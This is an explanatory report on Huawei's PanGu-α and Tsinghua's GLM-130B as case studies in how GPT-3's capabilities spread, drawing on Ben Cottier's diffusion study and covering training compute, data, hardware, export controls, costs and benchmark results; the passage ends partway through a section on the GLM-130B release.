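# PanGu-α and GLM-130B: two Chinese case studies of how GPT-3's capabilities spread

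## GPT-3 and Ben Cottier's study of how it spread

PanGu-α and GLM-130B are large language models that Chinese teams built after the American company OpenAI described its model GPT-3 in May 2020. A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. GPT-3 was about ten times the size of the previous largest, Microsoft's Turing-NLG, and it could translate, answer questions or do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further training. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 but did not release the model, so anyone who wanted their own similar model had to build it.

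A group led by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and chip company, published PanGu-α in April 2021. Tsinghua University and the startup Zhipu.AI announced GLM-130B in August 2022. Ben Cottier discusses both in *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study he carried out in 2022 during a fellowship at the research organization Rethink Priorities. He uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of trained models, code, datasets and algorithmic ideas from one AI developer to others. He thinks the speed of diffusion matters because it affects who leads in AI, by what margin, and how many rivals are close behind.

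Neither Chinese model is a replication of GPT-3 in Cottier's sense. PanGu-α has more parameters than GPT-3 but, by his estimate, received so little training that it falls below his threshold for a "GPT-3-like" model. GLM-130B is above the threshold, and he thinks it is probably better than GPT-3, but he spent only about two hours assessing it.

### GPT-3's size, training and release

GPT-3 is a neural network with 175 billion parameters, which are numbers set during training. In training, the network reads a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The training program then adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens. The trained parameter values are called the model's weights, and anyone who has them can run the model, modify it or train it further. GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes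 at two bytes per parameter. NVIDIA's A100, a leading AI chip of the period, has at most 80 gigabytes of memory, so even running GPT-3 takes several chips.

The size of the model and the amount of text give a good estimate of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. For each token the network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, one multiplication and one addition. Working out the adjustments takes about four more. Hence:

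training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP

OpenAI's own figure is 3.14 × 10^23. The formula is useful because developers often disclose a model's size and token count but not how much hardware they used or for how long.

OpenAI had some reason to expect that so large a model would pay off. Earlier in 2020 its researchers had found that a language model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, falls along a smooth curve as parameters, data and compute grow. Researchers call such regularities scaling laws. GPT-3 confirmed that the curve continued at a much larger scale. In March 2022 DeepMind, Google's London-based AI lab, published a revised law alongside a model named Chinchilla:

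L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With GPT-3's figures, the loss is about 2.00. The parameter term contributes only 0.06 of that and the data term 0.25, so by this estimate GPT-3 was limited far more by its amount of training text than by its number of parameters. Cottier calculated that a model with 15 billion parameters, trained on about 1.17 trillion tokens, would reach the same predicted loss using 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of GPT-3's compute. He points out that equal loss does not guarantee equal scores on particular tasks. Still, parameter count alone is a poor guide to what a model can do, and this applies to PanGu-α, which has 207 billion parameters.

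OpenAI's paper described GPT-3's architecture, training procedure and hyperparameters (the settings that developers choose before training starts). EleutherAI, an independent research collective that set out to rebuild GPT-3, based its hyperparameters on the published ones instead of searching for its own. OpenAI withheld the weights, the training code and the dataset, and released no smaller versions of the model. Customers could use GPT-3 and have it fine-tuned only through an online interface. Cottier estimates that OpenAI could have had the paper ready about four months earlier, and he attributes the delay partly to OpenAI's wish to postpone wide access to a powerful model.

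### How the study worked

Cottier spent roughly 500 hours on the research, most of them between April and August 2022. He started from a public database of machine learning systems, picked out the language models with the most training compute, and added others that people told him about or that appeared on a list of recent Chinese models. He chose nine of these for detailed case studies, giving priority to models that resembled GPT-3, were direct attempts to replicate it, or were clearly influenced by it.

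He also consulted about 30 experts. About 17 had experience building large language models, and the rest worked in AI governance. Most of the teams behind the nine models gave him little information. He lists developers of GPT-NeoX-20B (EleutherAI's model), Gopher and BLOOM as exceptions, but nobody from Huawei or its partners. His account of PanGu-α therefore relies heavily on what that team chose to publish.

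Cottier defines a GPT-3-like model as a dense neural network that learned to predict text, took at least 10^23 FLOP to train, and was trained on enough data to roughly follow known scaling laws. "Dense" means that every parameter takes part in processing every token. This excludes designs that switch on only part of the network at a time and can therefore reach enormous parameter counts with relatively little compute.

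The compute threshold is about a third of what GPT-3 used, which was still high in 2020. According to Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*, the first models to pass 10^23 FLOP were two of DeepMind's Go-playing systems in 2017, and the next at a similar scale was Google's chatbot Meena in 2020. GPT-2, OpenAI's previous language model, was below the threshold. Cottier concedes that compute is a flawed proxy for ability, since a developer can waste any amount of it. He uses it anyway because developers have strong financial reasons not to waste it, and because it allows a rough comparison between English and Chinese models when they have few tests in common.

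The study distinguishes four mechanisms of diffusion:

- Open publication: the authors make a model, dataset, piece of code or idea public, or permit someone else to.
- Replication: a developer trains the same architecture from scratch and lands within 2% of the original's scores on the same benchmarks. Cottier calls the 2% somewhat arbitrary.
- Incremental research: a developer makes a relatively small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better model.
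- Multiple discovery: two developers arrive at the same result independently. This one matters mainly as a check, because a result that others were about to find anyway would have spread even if its authors had kept quiet. Cottier doubts that it played much part in the spread of GPT-3-like models.

Cottier left out leaks by staff and espionage because he saw no sign that they had been relevant so far. But a study based on papers, public posts and interviews would be unlikely to find a theft. He acknowledges the bias in his method but is still 80% confident that the first three mechanisms on the list were the most common and most important in his cases.

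Neither Chinese model counts as a replication, because a replication must have an identical architecture. Incremental research is the closest fit, but its definition requires a result at least comparable to the original. GLM-130B meets that definition if Cottier is right about its quality. PanGu-α arguably does not, because he is 90% confident that it is clearly less capable than GPT-3. He included PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B because they looked like failed efforts to produce a GPT-3-like model.

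The number nine refers to two different groups of models in the study. The nine full case studies cover seven GPT-3-like models, including GPT-3 itself, plus PanGu-α and GPT-NeoX-20B. A wider but shallower survey of models up to September 1, 2022 found thirteen GPT-3-like models, including GLM-130B, which is not among the nine case studies. Elsewhere, Rethink Priorities refers to nine "other" GPT-3-like models that were not explicit replication attempts. That figure appears to be the thirteen minus GPT-3, OPT-175B, and the two models released after OPT-175B, BLOOM and GLM-130B.

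### When the models appeared

A developer may finish training a model long before announcing it, so the table gives two dates for each model. The training dates are mostly Cottier's estimates. He considers those for Gopher, OPT-175B and BLOOM accurate to about a month, and some of the others much less precise. The last column gives his judgment when he wrote the study.

| Model | Developer | Finished training | Announced | Parameters | Compared with GPT-3 |
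|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | before May 2020 | May 2020 | 175 billion | n/a |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | about October 2020 | April 2021 | 207 billion | worse |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | 280 billion | better |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | about July 2021 | October 2021 | 245 billion | likely as powerful |
| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu | about September 2021 | December 2021 | 260 billion | likely as powerful |
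| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | 175 billion | similar |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | July 2022 | 176 billion | similar |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu.AI | by August 2022 | August 2022 | 130 billion | better |

Cottier's summary highlights two intervals: seven months until someone produced a better model than GPT-3 (Gopher), and 23 months until someone succeeded in an explicit attempt to replicate it (OPT-175B). The first interval ends when Gopher finished training, but the second ends when Meta published OPT-175B. OPT-175B finished training after about 20 months, and DeepMind published Gopher after about 19, so the outside world learned of DeepMind's success only five months before Meta's. The year in which DeepMind said nothing about Gopher is the more instructive part of this history for anyone trying to judge from public announcements how far behind a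 rival is.

OPT-175B's status as a replication of GPT-3 is doubtful. Its accuracy averaged about 2% below GPT-3's across the 14 benchmarks on which both were tested, which puts it at the edge of Cottier's definition. Practitioners complained that it was much worse in practice. In January 2023 Cottier added a note accepting that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. He told a commenter that if he were starting again, he probably would not class OPT-175B as a successful replication. He knew of only one other explicit attempt of comparable ambition, by EleutherAI, which stopped at 20 billion parameters with clearly weaker results. If OPT-175B doesn't count, nobody in his survey had publicly replicated GPT-3 more than two years after its paper came out.

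OPT-175B did make it easier to get the weights of a GPT-3-like model. Meta let researchers apply for them, and Cottier guessed that hundreds to thousands of researchers could get a copy. Two months later BigScience, an open research collaboration that the AI company Hugging Face started with French state research bodies, put BLOOM's weights online for anyone to download. Before these releases, developers of GPT-3-like models had generally kept the weights to themselves, so a newcomer who wanted such a model had to train one.

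The two 2021 models from Inspur and Baidu are probably better evidence than PanGu-α of whether Chinese developers could train at GPT-3's scale. Inspur, a large Chinese technology company, reported 4,095 petaFLOP/s-days of training for Yuan 1.0, against 3,640 for GPT-3. One petaFLOP/s-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Yuan 1.0 therefore took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, an eighth more than GPT-3 and about seven times Cottier's estimate for PanGu-α. He found no sign of direct help from government or universities.

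The figures for ERNIE 3.0 Titan are less definite. The internet company Baidu trained it with computing support from Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-sponsored institute that also partnered with Huawei on PanGu-α. Baidu's paper gives no clear total for compute but mentions requirements similar to GPT-3's, which Cottier took as a sign of comparable scale. He inferred the abilities of both ERNIE 3.0 Titan and Yuan 1.0 from compute, and did not assess Yuan 1.0's performance himself. The two models are therefore good evidence that Chinese companies were training at GPT-3's scale by the second half of 2021, but weaker evidence that the results were as good.

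### Limits that Cottier states

All nine case studies come from one narrow field, large language models, and Cottier warns that a few counterexamples could overturn some of his generalizations. He guessed that if the cases did not generalize at all, the probabilities he assigns to his broader claims would change by about 20 percentage points on average. He adds that many of his main conclusions rest on argument and intuition, with little hard evidence.

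Cottier's numbers are also uncertain, and many of his estimates span a factor of ten. For HyperCLOVA, a Korean model that the internet company Naver announced in May 2021, the uncertainty comes from conflicting sources. One public database lists its training compute as 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which would put it below Cottier's threshold. Naver's press release gives 204 billion parameters and 560 billion tokens, which works out to 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP under the formula, more than twice GPT-3's figure. Cottier settled on roughly 5 × 10^23, counted the model as GPT-3-like, and gave it a 50% chance of being at least as powerful as GPT-3.

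Cottier had less time to study GLM-130B than PanGu-α. PanGu-α had been public for a year when he began his research. GLM-130B came out on August 4, 2022, in the last month of his main research period, and he says he mostly did not take into account information that appeared from September onward.

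## PanGu-α: a larger model than GPT-3, trained on Huawei's chips

### Who built it and why

Huawei, Peng Cheng Laboratory, Peking University and the startup Recurrent AI developed PanGu-α. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) note that OpenAI limited access to GPT-3 and trained it mainly on English text. They wanted a very large Chinese model to support public research on the language.

Huawei also had products to promote, since it had designed its own AI chip, the Ascend 910, and its own software for training neural networks, MindSpore. In *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, the political scientists Ding and Xiao (2023) examined 26 large Chinese models from 2020 to 2022 and found that companies liked to advertise their use of domestic hardware and software, with PanGu-α as one example. Huawei's choice of chip was unusual, since only 3 of the 26 projects explicitly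 reported training without NVIDIA's chips.

A provincial-level government sponsors Peng Cheng Laboratory, which was founded in Shenzhen in March 2018. Ding and Xiao describe it as one of three state-sponsored laboratories that pool money, staff and computing from government, industry and universities. They suggest that this newer approach may suit expensive AI models better than grants, the Chinese government's traditional way of funding research.

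The laboratory's main contribution to PanGu-α was the computer. According to the model's description on Hugging Face, the laboratory led the joint team, and all of the training ran on its Cloud Brain II platform. The platform had about 4,000 chips, according to slides by Gao Wen, the laboratory's director (*The Open Source Ecosystem and Data Sharing Security System*), so PanGu-α used roughly half of it. The technical paper doesn't include a budget, so it is unclear how the partners divided the cost.

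### What the team took from GPT-3 and what it added

Like GPT-3, PanGu-α is a Transformer, the standard neural network design for language. Zeng and colleagues chose this design because of GPT-3's success and their own preliminary experiments. They warn that some other designs learn slowly or become unstable as they grow. They also borrowed GPT-3's "few-shot" tests, which put a few solved examples in the model's input, and a filter that scores documents for quality and discards those with low scores. OpenAI had described all of this in its paper, so the team didn't need GPT-3's weights or code.

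The main change to the architecture is an extra "query layer" on top of the network's 64 ordinary layers. A Transformer uses attention to weigh the earlier tokens, comparing a list of numbers called a query with a similar list for each of those tokens. In an ordinary layer the query comes from the token at the current position, while in the query layer it comes from a learned list of numbers that represents the next position, which the model has to fill. Zeng and colleagues report no experiment without this layer, so it is unclear how much it helps.

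The training text took more work. The three largest Chinese collections the team knew of held between 100 and 300 gigabytes, against 570 gigabytes for GPT-3. The team gathered nearly 80 terabytes of raw text and cut it down to 1.1 terabytes:

- Rules removed web pages with fewer than 150 characters or less than 60% Chinese characters, along with advertisements and navigation bars.
- Filters removed spam, low-quality documents, and any document with more than three of 724 "sensitive words".
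- A deduplication program removed documents that largely repeated others.

To choose the filter settings, the team trained a small 350-million-parameter model on samples of the cleaned text. The team kept the settings that made this model better at predicting a separate set of high-quality text. About 715 gigabytes of the final corpus came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and 299 gigabytes from e-books. News, encyclopedias and public datasets made up the rest. All this required only eight servers, and a cleaning pass over 20 terabytes took about three days.

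### Splitting the model over 2,048 chips

The largest model's parameters take up about 750 gigabytes, and training needs several times more memory than that. AI chips of the time had 30 to 40 gigabytes each. MindSpore combined five techniques to fit the work onto the cluster:

- Data parallelism gives different batches of text to different copies of the model, then combines what they learned.
- Op-level model parallelism cuts the large tables of numbers inside each layer into slices and puts each slice on a different chip.
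- Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers on different chips, and the text passes from one group to the next.
- Optimizer parallelism divides up the bookkeeping for parameter updates, which every copy of the model would otherwise duplicate.
- Rematerialization discards intermediate results and recalculates them when needed, which saves memory at the price of extra arithmetic.

The team divided the 64 layers into 16 stages and each stage into 8 slices, so one copy of the model occupied 128 chips and the full cluster of 2,048 chips held 16 copies. The team arranged the work by connection speed. Slices of the same layer exchange data constantly, so they ran inside one server, where connections are fastest. Stages ran on different servers in the same rack, and copies ran on different racks.

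Huawei open-sourced the MindSpore module that handles this splitting, which made it easier for others to train large models, at least on Huawei's chips. Zeng and colleagues do not report how long the main run took or what share of the chips' peak speed it reached. Readers could have used those two numbers to estimate training compute directly.

### Test results

The team trained three models, with 2.6 billion, 13 billion and 207 billion parameters, and usually calls the largest "200B". It ran standard benchmarks only on the two smaller ones. The 2.6B model beat CPM, an earlier Chinese model of the same size, on 14 of 16 tasks in few-shot tests. The 13B model scored about 3 points higher than the 2.6B model on average, though it did worse at judging whether one sentence follows from another.

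The only numerical results for the largest model measure how well it predicts text. Its perplexity on held-out web pages was 15.59, against 17.69 for the 13B model and 19.33 for the 2.6B model. A perplexity of 16 means that the model's average uncertainty about the next token is equivalent to choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. Part of the largest model's advantage may come from its training text rather than its size, because the test pages came from Common Crawl, which made up 63% of its training mix but only 10% of the smaller models'.

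Zeng and colleagues also show samples of the largest model's writing. They judged about 90% of its output acceptable in its best areas, such as poetry, summaries, dialogue and fiction. Its long answers to questions included irrelevant, repetitive or illogical sentences. The developers chose and judged these examples themselves, and the paper does not compare the largest model with GPT-3 on any task.

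### How much text the largest model read

Cottier's verdict that PanGu-α is worse than GPT-3 therefore rests on its training compute. He reads a figure of about 40 billion training tokens off the paper's graph of training loss. With 207 billion parameters, that gives 5 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's compute and half of his threshold for a GPT-3-like model. Ding and Xiao also state that the team stopped after 40 billion tokens, but this is hardly independent confirmation, because Cottier credits them with pointing out the gap between the two models' token counts. They also give two different compute figures, 796 petaFLOP/s-days (about 6.9 × 10^22 FLOP) in the text and 5.83 × 10^22 FLOP in their table.

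Other numbers in the PanGu-α paper point to far more training. The table of training settings lists 130,000 steps next to the number 2,048, then another 130,000 next to 1,024. Each training sequence was 1,024 tokens long. If 2,048 and 1,024 are batch sizes, meaning the number of sequences the model read per step, the total is:

130,000 × 2,048 × 1,024 + 130,000 × 1,024 × 1,024 ≈ 409 billion tokens

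A separate table gives the size of each text source and how many times the model passed through it. Multiplying these two numbers for each source and adding the results gives about 318 billion tokens. The table below compares the three readings with GPT-3. Its last column uses DeepMind's scaling law from the previous section, which is only a rough guide here because DeepMind did not fit it to this Chinese corpus.

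| Basis for the estimate | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Compute relative to GPT-3 | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of training loss | 40 billion | 5.0 × 10^22 | 0.16 | 2.19 |
| Passes through each source | 318 billion | 3.9 × 10^23 | 1.3 | 1.99 |
| Steps, if the numbers are batch sizes | 409 billion | 5.1 × 10^23 | 1.6 | 1.98 |
| GPT-3, for comparison | 300 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 1 | 2.00 |

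On the first reading, PanGu-α is a very large model that was trained far less than GPT-3. On the other two, it easily passes Cottier's threshold, might have been about as good in Chinese as GPT-3 was in English, and would have been the first GPT-3-like model from China, before Yuan 1.0.

The 40 billion figure is the most likely of the three. The numbers 2,048 and 1,024 match the team's chip counts, since it started with 2,048 chips and moved half of them to other experiments partway through. Zeng and colleagues remark that the largest model's batch size was "not comparable" to those of the smaller models, whose rows list 512 and 1,024, which would be odd if the column showed batch sizes. A table in Huawei Ascend's documentation lists batch sizes for GPT-3, OPT, PaLM and BLOOM but leaves PanGu-α's blank, which suggests that the paper never disclosed one.

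The table behind the 318 billion figure contradicts itself. Its numbers imply that the model was trained on 94 billion tokens from public datasets, or 30% of the total, but it lists their weight in the training mix as 10%. The table may describe a planned run that the team never completed.

There is some evidence on the other side. Training on 40 billion tokens over 260,000 steps would mean about 150 sequences, or roughly 154,000 tokens, per step. That would be a very small batch for so large a model, since GPT-3's batches grew to 3.2 million tokens. The developers' description of their models as "under-trained" does not help much, because they applied it to all three sizes and based it on the loss still falling when training ended.

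The hardware could have handled either amount. According to *PanGu-π* (2023), a later paper in the series, the Ascend 910 can perform 256 trillion low-precision operations per second. At 30% of that speed, training on 40 billion tokens would take four to seven days, depending on how many chips were running, and training on the larger amount would take about 50 days. The 30% is a modest guess, since *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) reports 45% on a cluster of 2,128 GPUs. *Yuan 1.0* also gives the size of PanGu-α's corpus, but not how much of it the model was trained on.

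No public evidence settles the question. Cottier acknowledges that his compute estimate could be wrong, and his 90% confidence that PanGu-α is clearly less capable than GPT-3 looks somewhat too high given these discrepancies.

### When the team finished

The paper's description of the corpus contradicts Cottier's estimate that training finished in about October 2020. The Common Crawl portion covers January 2018 to December 2020, so training on the corpus as described could not have finished before the end of that period. One of the sample summaries is of a news article dated April 21, 2021, so the team was still trying out the model in the week of publication.

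The team published on April 26, 2021, so training probably ended in the preceding four months, which is long enough for even the 50-day run. The safest figure for the delay is therefore the 11 months between the publication of GPT-3 and PanGu-α. The correction does not affect Cottier's finding that Gopher was the first model to surpass GPT-3, but it means PanGu-α is no longer evidence that a Chinese team had trained a model of this size within five months.

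### Which weights the team released

At publication, Zeng and colleagues were still deciding whether to offer the models for download or through an online interface. They later released the two smaller models, 2.6B and 13B, for download on OpenI, Peng Cheng Laboratory's site for open-source projects. OpenI's *PanGu-α Introduction* lists no file for the 200B model. Gao's slides mark the data, algorithm, model and service as open for "200B+13B", but the download page is better evidence of what people could get.

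The training script accepts "200B" as a setting, so the code for the largest model was public, but anyone who wanted the trained model would have had to repeat the training. Even running it took 64 Ascend 910 chips, compared with 8 for the smaller models. The largest version available to outsiders had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than GPT-3.

### Huawei's chip supply and its later models

Huawei designed the Ascend 910, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured it. In May 2020, the month OpenAI published GPT-3, the US Commerce Department changed its export rules for Huawei. Foreign factories that used American chipmaking equipment or software now needed a US license to make chips to Huawei's designs. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei and ended deliveries in mid-September, when a 120-day grace period ran out. In August the department extended the rule to chips designed by other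 companies, so Huawei could not simply buy substitutes. These rules targeted one company, unlike the controls of October 2022, which applied to China as a whole.

PanGu-α's chips therefore most likely came from stock TSMC had delivered before the cut-off. The project is good evidence that Huawei could design capable AI chips and write the software to run thousands of them together, but no evidence that China could manufacture them.

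Huawei's next very large model used far fewer chips. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained PanGu-Σ, a model with 1.085 trillion parameters, on 512 Ascend 910s for about 100 days. The model is sparse, so only a small part of it processes each token. They moved some of the data structures used in training into the servers' ordinary memory, and estimated that the model would otherwise have needed more than 1,000 chips. They present this as a way to work with a limited cluster and do not mention export rules, so the chip shortage may or may not have been the reason.

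PanGu-Σ started from the weights of the 13B PanGu-α, and its developers compared it only with that version of PanGu-α, not with the 200B model. On 16 Chinese datasets, the 13B PanGu-α averaged 48.6 points, Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan 60.7 and PanGu-Σ 64.6.

By 2025 Huawei was training on a much larger scale. In April it reported training Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens with 8,192 Ascend chips. Epoch AI estimates the training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about 35 times GPT-3's and half its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023. Huawei reported that the model outperformed Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and was competitive with DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model at the time. A month later it described Pangu Ultra MoE, a sparse model with 718 billion parameters, which it trained on about 6,000 Ascend chips and rated comparable to DeepSeek-R1.

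Huawei had by then turned to SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, for newer Ascend chips, but in 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC-made chip inside.

On June 30, 2025, Huawei released the weights of two later models, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters. Within days, an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI alleged that the larger one was suspiciously similar to Qwen 2.5 14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied having built it by further training another company's model. The allegation did not concern Pangu Ultra, but if it were true, the 72B model would be weaker evidence of what Huawei can train from scratch on its own chips.

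## GLM-130B: matching GPT-3 with sponsored computing and public tools

### Seven months from idea to trained model

GLM-130B began in a university group that did not have enough computing to train it. *GLM-130B* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2022) traces the project to a December 2021 brainstorming meeting at Tsinghua's Knowledge Engineering Group. (The first author is not the Zeng who led the PanGu-α paper.) The group wanted a dense model that worked well in both Chinese and English, and that anyone could download and run on a single server.

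In 2021, the group had trained a dense model with 10 billion parameters and helped build WuDao, a sparse model with 1.75 trillion. It still significantly underestimated how hard it would be to train a dense model with more than 100 billion. The first attempt, in January 2022, used a small number of sponsored chips. Hardware failed at random, memory ran out, and training became unstable. Another Tsinghua group, which specializes in parallel computing, helped fix most of the bugs.

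By March the team was still short of computing power. It had found no organization willing to pay for such a large project and then let the team give the model away. Several partners offered trial runs on their machines, which used Huawei's Ascend 910, accelerators from the Chinese company Hygon, China's Sunway supercomputer processors, and NVIDIA chips. The team had to adapt its code to each type of chip, and eventually got its training method to run on all of them.

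On April 26, Zhipu.AI offered 96 servers with eight NVIDIA A100 chips each, 768 in all. Training ran from May 6 to July 3, and the team announced the model on August 4. Zeng and colleagues do not say why they used A100s for the final run. Most likely, these were the chips Zhipu.AI had to offer, though training on some of the other machines had also been much slower than expected. The trial runs are evidence that the code worked on Chinese chips, but not that a Chinese cluster could have trained the whole model in two months.

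Zhipu.AI, a sponsor of the project, had its own interest in it. Three of the student developers had interned there, some of its staff co-authored the paper, and it later built products on the model.

The GLM-130B project took seven months from its first meeting to the end of training. That meeting took place about 19 months after GPT-3 was announced, so most of the 26 months between the two models' announcements passed before the project began.

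### Filling in blanks

Instead of GPT-3's next-token prediction, GLM-130B used a method called General Language Model, which the Tsinghua group had developed earlier. The training program removes stretches of a text, and the model has to restore them one token at a time:

- In 30% of the training sequences, the program removes short stretches, about three tokens long on average, until 15% of the text is missing.
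- In the other 70%, it removes everything after a random point. The model has to continue the text, much as GPT-3 would.

GLM-130B differs from GPT-3 mainly in attention. In GPT-3, each token can draw only on earlier ones, whereas in GLM-130B the tokens that remain in the text can draw on each other in both directions. Given "She put the key in the ___ and turned it", GLM-130B can use "turned it" to fill the gap.

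Blank-filling made up 95% of the training tokens. The other 5% came from 74 datasets of tasks, such as summarizing an article or answering a question about a passage, written out as instructions with correct answers. The team added these datasets to improve the model's performance on tasks for which it sees no examples. The 2020 version of GPT-3 had no such training.

### Preventing collapses in training

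The team spent months trying to stop the model's loss from suddenly jumping after it had been falling for a while. Sometimes the loss never recovered. Zeng and colleagues report more than 30 failed trials at this scale. The failures were partly due to storing most numbers in a 16-bit format, which saves memory but cannot hold values above about 65,000. Three changes helped most.

The first was DeepNorm, a newly published way of combining each layer's input with its output:

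new signal = LayerNorm(α × input + layer(input)), where α = √(2 × number of layers)

LayerNorm rescales the result to a standard range. GLM-130B has 70 layers, so α is about 11.8, and the existing signal counts for almost twelve times as much as usual. The team also made the layers' initial weights smaller by the same factor, so no single layer can change the signal much early in training.

The second change was to shrink the gradients of the embedding layer, which turns each token into a list of numbers. Gradients determine how training adjusts the parameters, and this layer's were often several orders of magnitude larger than those of other layers. A spike in the gradients usually came a few steps before a collapse. The team multiplied the embedding layer's gradients by 0.1, which removed most of the spikes. The team had first used this method in CogView, an image generator.

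The third was to calculate part of the attention step in 32 bits, because the scores had grown too large for 16.

The final run had only three loss spikes, all late in training, though it stopped many times because of hardware failures. After 20,000 steps, roughly two-fifths of the way through, the team found a mistake in its instruction data. The team corrected the data, but the model retained what it had learned from the faulty version.

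### What the team took from others

GLM-130B is a good example of what Cottier calls a "diffusion cascade", in which published tools, data and smaller models help others rebuild a model that was never released.

| What the team used | Published by | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden size of 12,288 | OpenAI, in the GPT-3 paper | sets how many numbers represent each token inside the network |
| The Pile | EleutherAI | 1.2 terabytes of English text |
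| WuDaoCorpora | Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | 1 terabyte of Chinese text |
| Megatron | NVIDIA | splits a model across many chips |
| DeepSpeed | Microsoft | splits a model and schedules the work |
| DeepNorm | Microsoft researchers | keeps training stable |
| Chinchilla scaling results | DeepMind | gave a reason to train on as many tokens as possible |

OpenAI directly supplied very little of this. The Pile, WuDaoCorpora, DeepNorm and the Chinchilla results all came out after GPT-3, so a team that started in mid-2020 would have had to do much more of the work itself. The Beijing academy is a government-sponsored laboratory, and Jie Tang, who led GLM-130B, was affiliated with it. Cottier classifies the project as a collaboration between industry, academia and government.

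The team still had to spend part of February debugging newly released versions of two public tools, Megatron and DeepSpeed. It also collected another 250 gigabytes of Chinese text from the web.

None of these tools provided computing, either. Cottier considers sponsored computing the most important factor in helping developers with few resources get close to GPT-3's level. His main examples are the cloud company CoreWeave's support for EleutherAI and a French state grant for BLOOM. GLM-130B fits this pattern, since full training began ten days after Zhipu.AI offered to sponsor the computing. Training stability was also an obstacle, and the team was still working on it in May.

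### Training compute and cost

The team trained GLM-130B on about 400 billion tokens, half Chinese and half English. The usual formula gives:

6 × 130 billion × 400 billion ≈ 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP

This is almost exactly GPT-3's figure. GLM-130B has a quarter fewer parameters than GPT-3 but was trained on a third more text. DeepMind's scaling law predicts a loss of 1.99 for GLM-130B and 2.00 for GPT-3, although the law was not designed for bilingual text or blank-filling.

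The hardware figures roughly agree with the formula. The team reports that the model's own calculations used 32.5% of the chips' peak speed. At that rate, 768 A100s running without interruption for 58 days would perform 3.9 × 10^23 operations. The formula's total is a fifth lower, which is plausible given the hardware failures.

Zeng and colleagues don't give a budget, but Cottier's prices allow a rough calculation:

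768 chips × 58 days × 24 hours ≈ 1.07 million chip-hours

Cottier used Google Cloud's rental price of $2.93 per A100 per hour, which puts the final run at about $3.1 million. He assumed that owning the hardware costs 30% as much as renting it, which would bring the figure to about $0.9 million. He estimated $12 million for GPT-3's final run and $1.7 million for OPT-175B's.

These figures leave out the failed trials. Cottier's rule of thumb is that a whole project uses about three times as much computing as its final run, which would put the total for GLM-130B between $3 million and $9 million.

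### Test results against GPT-3

The team compared GLM-130B with the original GPT-3 of 2020. Higher scores are better on all of these tests.

| Test | GLM-130B | GPT-3 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU: exam questions in 57 subjects, five examples | 44.8 | 43.9 |
| LAMBADA: last word of a passage, no examples | 80.2 | 76.2 |
| BIG-bench-lite: 24 varied tasks, no examples | 13.3 | 4.4 |
| BIG-bench-lite, one example | 14.9 | 11.3 |
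| BIG-bench-lite, three examples | 15.1 | 13.2 |
| Natural Questions: factual questions | 11.7 | 14.6 |
| Winograd273: what a pronoun refers to | 84.3 | 88.3 |

GLM-130B leads GPT-3 by less than one point on MMLU. On BIG-bench-lite, its lead shrinks from 9 points to 2 when the prompt includes three examples for both models, so a large part of its advantage was in identifying what a task required.

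Two-way attention and instruction data, the team's main departures from GPT-3, both help GLM-130B on these tests. A version of the model limited to one-way attention scored about the same as GPT-3 on LAMBADA, so the lead there comes from two-way attention. The instruction data probably explains much of the lead on BIG-bench-lite. On one task, which asks whether evidence supports a claim, GLM-130B scored 71.9 and GPT-3 scored −31.6, a difference that accounts for almost half of the 9-point overall gap. The instruction data included similar tasks, in which the model judged whether one statement follows from another.

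The team suspects that GLM-130B did worse on factual questions because it was trained on only about 200 billion English tokens. In Chinese, it beat Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan on all 12 datasets the team tested, and its instruction data included no Chinese tasks.

By August 2022, the GPT-3 of 2020 was no longer OpenAI's best model. Customers could use text-davinci-002, a successor that OpenAI had also trained on code and instructions. Google's PaLM was also further ahead, scoring 37.8 on BIG-bench-lite when given one example, compared with 14.9 for GLM-130B.

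An independent comparison came in November 2022 from HELM, a test suite that Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models created because developers were not comparing their models on a unified standard (Stanford CRFM, *Language Models are Changing AI*, 2022). In HELM's accuracy ranking, GLM-130B was roughly level with the original GPT-3, while text-davinci-002 came first. Cottier rated GLM-130B above GPT-3, though he suspected the team of highlighting its most favorable results. It seems safer to say that GLM-130B was about as good as GPT-3 in English and also capable in Chinese.

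### Compression and release

The team chose 130 billion parameters so that the model would fit on one server with eight 40-gigabyte A100s. The weights take up 260 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. OPT-175B and BLOOM needed a server with the more expensive 80-gigabyte chips.

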